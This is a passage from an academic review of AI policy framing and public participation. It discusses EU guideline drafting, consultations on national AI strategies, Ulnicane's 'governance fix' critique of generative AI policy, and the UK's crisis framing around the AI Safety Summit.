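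The compromise had substance. The guidelines state that certain fundamental rights are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger himself considered them "much better than anything China or the USA have". The campaign group Access Now, also a member, supported the guidelines' aims in *Laying down the law on AI* but regarded the guidelines as only a first step. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, draws on the drafting process for methods of putting ethical principles into practice. "Ethics washing" is therefore too strong a label for the whole exercise, although industry members seem to have weakened the text at an important point.

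The group is also an odd example of public engagement, because its members were experts and representatives of organisations. The wider public could comment on a draft for six weeks, and more than 500 people and organisations did. This part of the process was fairly responsive. Smuha describes several changes that followed, including a new section on trade-offs and a clearer separation of ethics from law, and the group published a summary of the comments and how it had dealt with them.

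Similar complaints about capture have continued. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting of the EU's code of practice for large AI models, which was open to some 1,000 participants. They found that the companies developing those models had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) examined the committee that drafts European AI standards and found that only 9 per cent of its members came from civil society. That is about 13 people, based on the total of 143 members given in Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Campaigners against lobbying have an interest in such findings, but others can check the number of seats and meetings.

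### What governments did when they asked

Most governments have not got far enough to face these difficulties. By Djeffal and colleagues' count, participation measures make up only 4.7 per cent of an average national strategy. Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, examined whether governments had consulted people about the strategies themselves. Their sample covered 68 countries and the EU, up to October 2022:

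- 43 had an AI strategy.
- 18 tried to engage their citizens in developing it.
- 13 issued an open invitation to comment.
- Four gave some evidence that comments had shaped the text: Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay.

Aaronson and Zable describe the last four as a subset of the 13, but Germany, which invited only organisations, is not on their list of open consultations. They also acknowledge that the German government never explicitly said how it had used the comments, and they infer that the comments had an influence from the space they receive in the strategy. On a strict reading, then, three governments held an open consultation and showed that it made a difference.

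Public consultation changed some countries' AI strategies more than others. Chile held regional meetings as well as an online consultation, and added new objectives to its strategy, including one on regulating personal data. An official in Uruguay answered every comment, which was feasible because there were only 28. The American government added a strategy for expanding public-private partnerships. Of the 46 people and organisations that commented, two-thirds were businesses, business groups or professional associations, and 9 per cent were individuals without an affiliation. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after they had finished writing their documents.

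*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) looked more closely at three later consultations on AI policy. Australia asked about responsible AI in 2023. In early 2024, Colombia asked about a roadmap for ethical AI, and the United States asked about openly available AI models.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Share from individuals | 36% (of 447 published) | 74% | 1.4% |
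| Share from firms or private sector | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Time to comment | about nine weeks | about five weeks | nine days |

Academics sent more than half of the Colombian comments. The Colombian ministry published its final roadmap six days after the deadline, kept the draft's structure and content, and claimed that the comments had improved it. The American agency said it had "listened to concerns" but did not show how they had affected its report. The Australian government published a response that matched specific concerns to specific measures, such as a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

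Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia, given their description of what it did. They also stress that less than 1 per cent of each population took part, but that is a poor test of a consultation. One per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, and no agency could read that many comments carefully. A few hundred comments could be enough to reveal a problem that officials had missed, but even a few million couldn't show how common an opinion is, because the people who write in are self-selected.

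### Why so few people reply

Low turnout may also be weaker evidence about governments than Aaronson and her co-authors suggest. Aaronson and Zable themselves discuss Olson's idea of "rational ignorance", which is that most people have little time and little influence over policy, so it makes sense for them to ignore most of it and concentrate on a few issues that affect them. AI is complicated, and a national strategy is remote from most people's daily lives. The American consultation on open models had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and many respondents answered only a few.

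If this explanation is right, more advertising would not help much. Governments might do better to rely on organisations that people join for other reasons, such as trade unions and patients' groups. But then the balance between organisations matters a great deal, and capture is again a problem.

The three countries offer some evidence that a government's effort to consult affects how many people comment. Australia, with the smallest population, held 12 public meetings and roundtables and received the most comments, while Colombia allowed little time and made its draft hard to find. However, the Australian consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment. This also fits Olson's argument, since people take an interest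 once a subject affects their own lives.

Canada's consultation on a new AI strategy in October 2025 lasted only 30 days but attracted more than 11,000 submissions, over twenty times as many as Australia's. The comparison is rough, because Canada used an online survey and public interest in AI had probably grown since 2023. Still, the complexity of the subject cannot fully explain low turnout. It may explain why respondents answered, on average, only about six of the 26 questions (about 64,400 answers in total).

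People still argued about whether the government was listening, even though it had received more replies. In the opinion piece *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Attard-Frost objects that many questions required specialised knowledge and that the format favoured business. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a rewritten survey and more balanced membership of the 28-person expert task force that advised the minister. Some of them then organised their own "People's Consultation on AI".

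The volume of replies also meant more work to read them. The ministry used four AI language models to sort the submissions and help draft the summary, and human reviewers checked the results. Attard-Frost accepts that automation has a place in consultations of this size, but criticises the ministry for not explaining how the models classified the answers or how the reviewers checked them. The summary recommends both robust regulation and a lighter regulatory framework to speed up construction, without indicating how many people wanted each or how the government would choose between them.

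## How later scholarship has used and extended the paper

An early use of the 2021 article came from philosophy, in Nordström's (2021) *AI under great uncertainty*. The paper argues that governments face "great uncertainty" when they decide whether and how to use AI in public services. Officials do not know all the possible consequences or even all their options, and more information would not fully solve this. Nordström therefore recommends paying attention to framing and making decisions in stages so that officials can learn as they go.

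Nordström cites Ulnicane and colleagues twice, once for the active and collaborative role that policy documents give the state, and once for the idea that these documents can present governance as a way to resolve controversy. Both citations are accurate, but Nordström's argument comes from decision theory and does not depend on them. Nordström also notes that when uncertainty is high, existing institutions are less likely to determine what political actors do, and two actors in the same economic position can see their interests quite differently. This point would have helped the 2021 article because it gives a good reason to expect frames to matter more for an emerging technology than for a settled one.

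The classification of 31 national strategies discussed earlier makes more substantial use of the article, because its aim was to find which countries put the most weight on each kind of state role. The researchers took this question from the article but not their coding scheme, since they derived their 13 functions from the strategies themselves. They also misquoted the role "enabler of societal engagement" as "enabler of societal change", which alters its meaning, because a government can enable change by funding companies without consulting the public.

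### "Governance fix?" and generative AI

Ulnicane's own *Governance fix?* (2024) extends the paper most directly. It uses ideas about framing and Responsible Innovation to study the first international policies on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The article appeared online in July 2024 and in print in 2025, in a special issue of *Policy and Society* that follows up the one from 2021. The editor's introduction, Taeihagh's *Governance of Generative AI* (2025), lists power imbalances and limited public engagement among the challenges of governing the technology.

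Ulnicane examines three initiatives. In the Hiroshima process, the G7 group of large advanced economies agreed on principles and a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD published reports on generative AI, and the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Ulnicane describes these initiatives as polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of decision-making cooperate, but adds that a few developed countries dominate it.

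The title alludes to the "technological fix", the idea that a technical solution can solve a complicated social problem quickly and cheaply. On this view, engineers are the best people to solve social problems and don't need to involve the public. Critics object that such fixes create new problems and fail to address the underlying one. In *Governance fix for generative AI?*, a post about the article, Ulnicane adds that these fixes help technology companies promote their own interests and let policymakers avoid looking for more complex answers.

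In a governance fix, experts apply the same thinking to rules, drawing them up quickly and without public debate about what the technology is for. Suppose a city gives lonely pensioners a chatbot, which is a technological fix. Experts might then test whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The test would be worthwhile, but it would also be a governance fix if nobody had asked the pensioners whether they would prefer more visitors.

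Ulnicane found that the three initiatives dealt mainly with risk, and that much of the debate was about existential risks versus immediate ones. The initiatives paid relatively little attention to the purpose of generative AI or to how it could help with major social problems. The public's role was to adapt and help reduce risks. Ulnicane calls it a paradox that the public uses the technology widely while technical experts govern it narrowly.

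The focus on risk partly reflects the choice of sources, since the organisers of a safety summit could hardly have avoided the subject. The lack of public debate about aims is a more serious objection than speed. The comparison with technological fixes overstates the problem with speed, because quick rules written by experts could be a reasonable form of tentative governance if other people had a real chance to revise them later.

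Ulnicane also argues that suppliers have pushed generative AI and that public demand for it is unclear. Widespread use is a kind of demand, so this claim is compatible with the paradox only if "demand" means more than use, such as a public wish to apply AI to a particular problem.

As an alternative, Ulnicane wants governments to enable wide public participation to reduce the imbalance of power between large technology companies and everyone else. The documents of 2016 to 2018 proposed much the same remedy, and her version faces the same difficulties in reaching consensus, covering the cost and avoiding capture.

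### Did the public's role shrink?

Ulnicane and colleagues found high hopes for an active public in the earlier documents, while Ulnicane found only a limited role for the public in the later ones. The two sets of documents are too different to show that policymakers lost interest in the public after ChatGPT appeared.

Governments and intergovernmental bodies produced the later documents. The earlier ones also came from think tanks, research institutes and trade union bodies, which wrote several of the strongest passages on public engagement. An institute such as AI Now can call for communities to help design AI systems without having to organise their involvement.

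Comparing one summit with another would be fairer. The ITU's report on its 2017 "AI for Good" summit, which belongs to the earlier set, stressed the needs of vulnerable people, while the 2023 British summit concentrated on risk. But the British summit was about safety, so the events' different purposes could explain the contrast.

The idea of a passive public was also present earlier. The 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, one of the 49 documents, called for public policies to "help ease society's adaptation to AI applications". This is close to the role that Ulnicane found for the public in the documents on generative AI.

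Drawing on consultations, *A tale of two controversies* (2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT, efforts to hold AI to account by focusing on real incidents lost ground to more general talk about AI. The study argues that people organise around specific uses of AI that they can examine and challenge. Someone whom a railway station's cameras keep misidentifying knows what went wrong and whom to complain to, but a general-purpose technology offers no such target. Australia's Robodebt scandal fits this explanation, since it may have encouraged people to comment on AI policy. If this explanation is right, the public's limited role in the later documents may be due partly to how general the technology is, as well as to officials' preferences.

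### State roles in Ulnicane's recent papers

Ulnicane returned to the roles of the state in conference papers from 2025 and 2026. These are work in progress, and their abstracts give conclusions without the supporting passages. In *Beyond the regulatory state?*, Ulnicane finds that recent OECD documents on generative AI present the state mostly as a risk mitigator, a safety guarantor and an observer.

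The guarantor is the only one of these three roles among the five that the 2021 article stresses. The moderator and the enabler of societal engagement are not prominent, though they would do most to bring the public into decisions. Ulnicane concludes that a state of this kind reinforces the power of the large companies instead of reshaping it.

The role of promoter is not prominent in the OECD documents either, but that is probably specific to them, since Radu found that support for innovation still dominates national strategies. The OECD documents are therefore a poor guide to governments' own strategies, let alone their actions.

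A related abstract, *The roles of government and power asymmetries*, distinguishes how much a government intervenes from the role it takes, such as regulator, risk manager, funder, buyer or enabler of public participation. The distinction matters because a very active government can still strengthen dominant companies. For example, a ministry that buys chatbots for all its staff from a large technology company adds to that company's revenue and influence, even if a regulator restricts it elsewhere.

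In *Power and politics in framing the roles of government in AI policy*, written for a 2026 conference, Ulnicane asks why some government roles dominate and others are absent. She argues that large technology companies have economic, political and ideational power, and that each kind reinforces the others. A rich company can lobby officials and fund academics, and it benefits further if people come to assume that social problems have technical solutions.

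This could help to show how power is distributed among non-state actors, a question the 2021 article left open. But the influence of ideas will be hard to demonstrate from policy documents alone. An official who writes about AI in the same terms as a technology company may have given in to lobbying or may agree with the company, and the text would look the same in both cases.

### How strategies persuade

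Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, argue that research on key terms and governance frameworks cannot explain why a reader would feel that anyone needs to act soon. They want to go beyond work on how AI policies frame controversies, for which they cite Ulnicane's 2024 article. The objection applies equally to the 2021 article, because a list of roles identifies who should act but does not explain this sense of urgency.

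Bucher and colleagues analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020. They also interviewed three policy experts, and one of the researchers took part in three committees that were drafting strategies. They found three narratives:

- The strategies attach values such as fairness to AI.
- They connect AI with national identity and everyday life. The Czech strategy, for example, credits the Czech writer Karel Čapek with coining the word "robot".
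- They set fear against hope and call on people to take responsibility. Belgium's strategy promises that AI "can set us free" and then warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind".

Bucher and colleagues call the combination "normative entrainment through affect", meaning that a text brings its readers' thoughts and feelings into line with certain values. They did not measure what readers felt, so this effect is a hypothesis. They also used software to score the emotional tone of each strategy, and Austria's and Iceland's scored as more negative than many others. The method relies heavily on lists of positive and negative words, so a sober discussion of risk could get the same score as an attempt to frighten people.

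The interviews are more useful, although there were only three. One adviser said a strategy was meant to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled a country where the president had imposed the rhetoric. Ulnicane and colleagues had no such evidence for their reading of what the policy writers intended.

The 2021 article partly addresses the criticism. A policy frame is itself a story, so reconstructing one already involves more than collecting key terms. Ulnicane and colleagues also noticed the emotional tone of the documents, which describe the benefits of AI in superlatives. They quoted an American plan's claim that AI could "revolutionize how we live, work, learn and communicate", but they did not examine how the documents arouse pride or fear.

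Frame analysis can also distinguish fears that a study of emotions groups together. Bucher and colleagues put the fear of harm and the fear of falling behind in the same narrative, but the two can support opposite policies. A government worried about biased recruitment software has a reason to regulate, while one worried about losing a technological race has a reason to hurry. In the 2021 article's terms, the first has reason to act as a guarantor and the second as a promoter.

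The study of narratives shows that the 2021 account leaves out the duties strategies assign to individuals. Slovakia's strategy urges entrepreneurs to learn to use their data efficiently, and Cyprus's expects teachers to learn new skills and methods. The headings "state" and "society" do not clearly capture the difference between having a duty to adapt and having a say in decisions.

Bucher and colleagues also found that the strategies often treat AI as an unstoppable change that countries must respond to. This may help to explain why the public appears passive in Ulnicane's later work, because if AI is coming regardless, the public has little to decide except how to adapt.

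### A frame of crisis in British policy

None of these studies establishes whether a frame changes what a government does. Ulnicane and colleagues left that question to future research, and Cheung takes it up for Britain in *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025). In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung noted that regulators typically try to balance AI's assumed risks and benefits. Ulnicane and colleagues found a similar balance in the policy documents they studied. After the release of ChatGPT and other prominent models, talk of "existential threats" to humanity was widespread. Cheung finds that the British government changed its approach in response to this perceived crisis and the accompanying threat frame.

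The timing is consistent with the frame having influenced policy. In March 2023 the UK government proposed to rely on existing regulators, without a new AI law. By November it had hosted the AI Safety Summit and announced an AI Safety Institute. But the models themselves had surprised even some experts, and the government might have reacted to them regardless of how people described the danger, so the timing alone can't show how much the frame mattered.

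The form of the reaction is better evidence, because the government would probably not have set up an institute to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities if its main worry had been copyright or lost jobs. A sense of emergency also favours people who can act quickly, such as officials, company executives and technical experts, and leaves little time for public debate about what AI is for. Cheung's account may help explain the narrow governance that Ulnicane criticises, since the British summit was one of Ulnicane's three cases. However, the shift seems to have affected British institutions more than British law, as Clingendael's 2026 comparison still describes British regulation as light.
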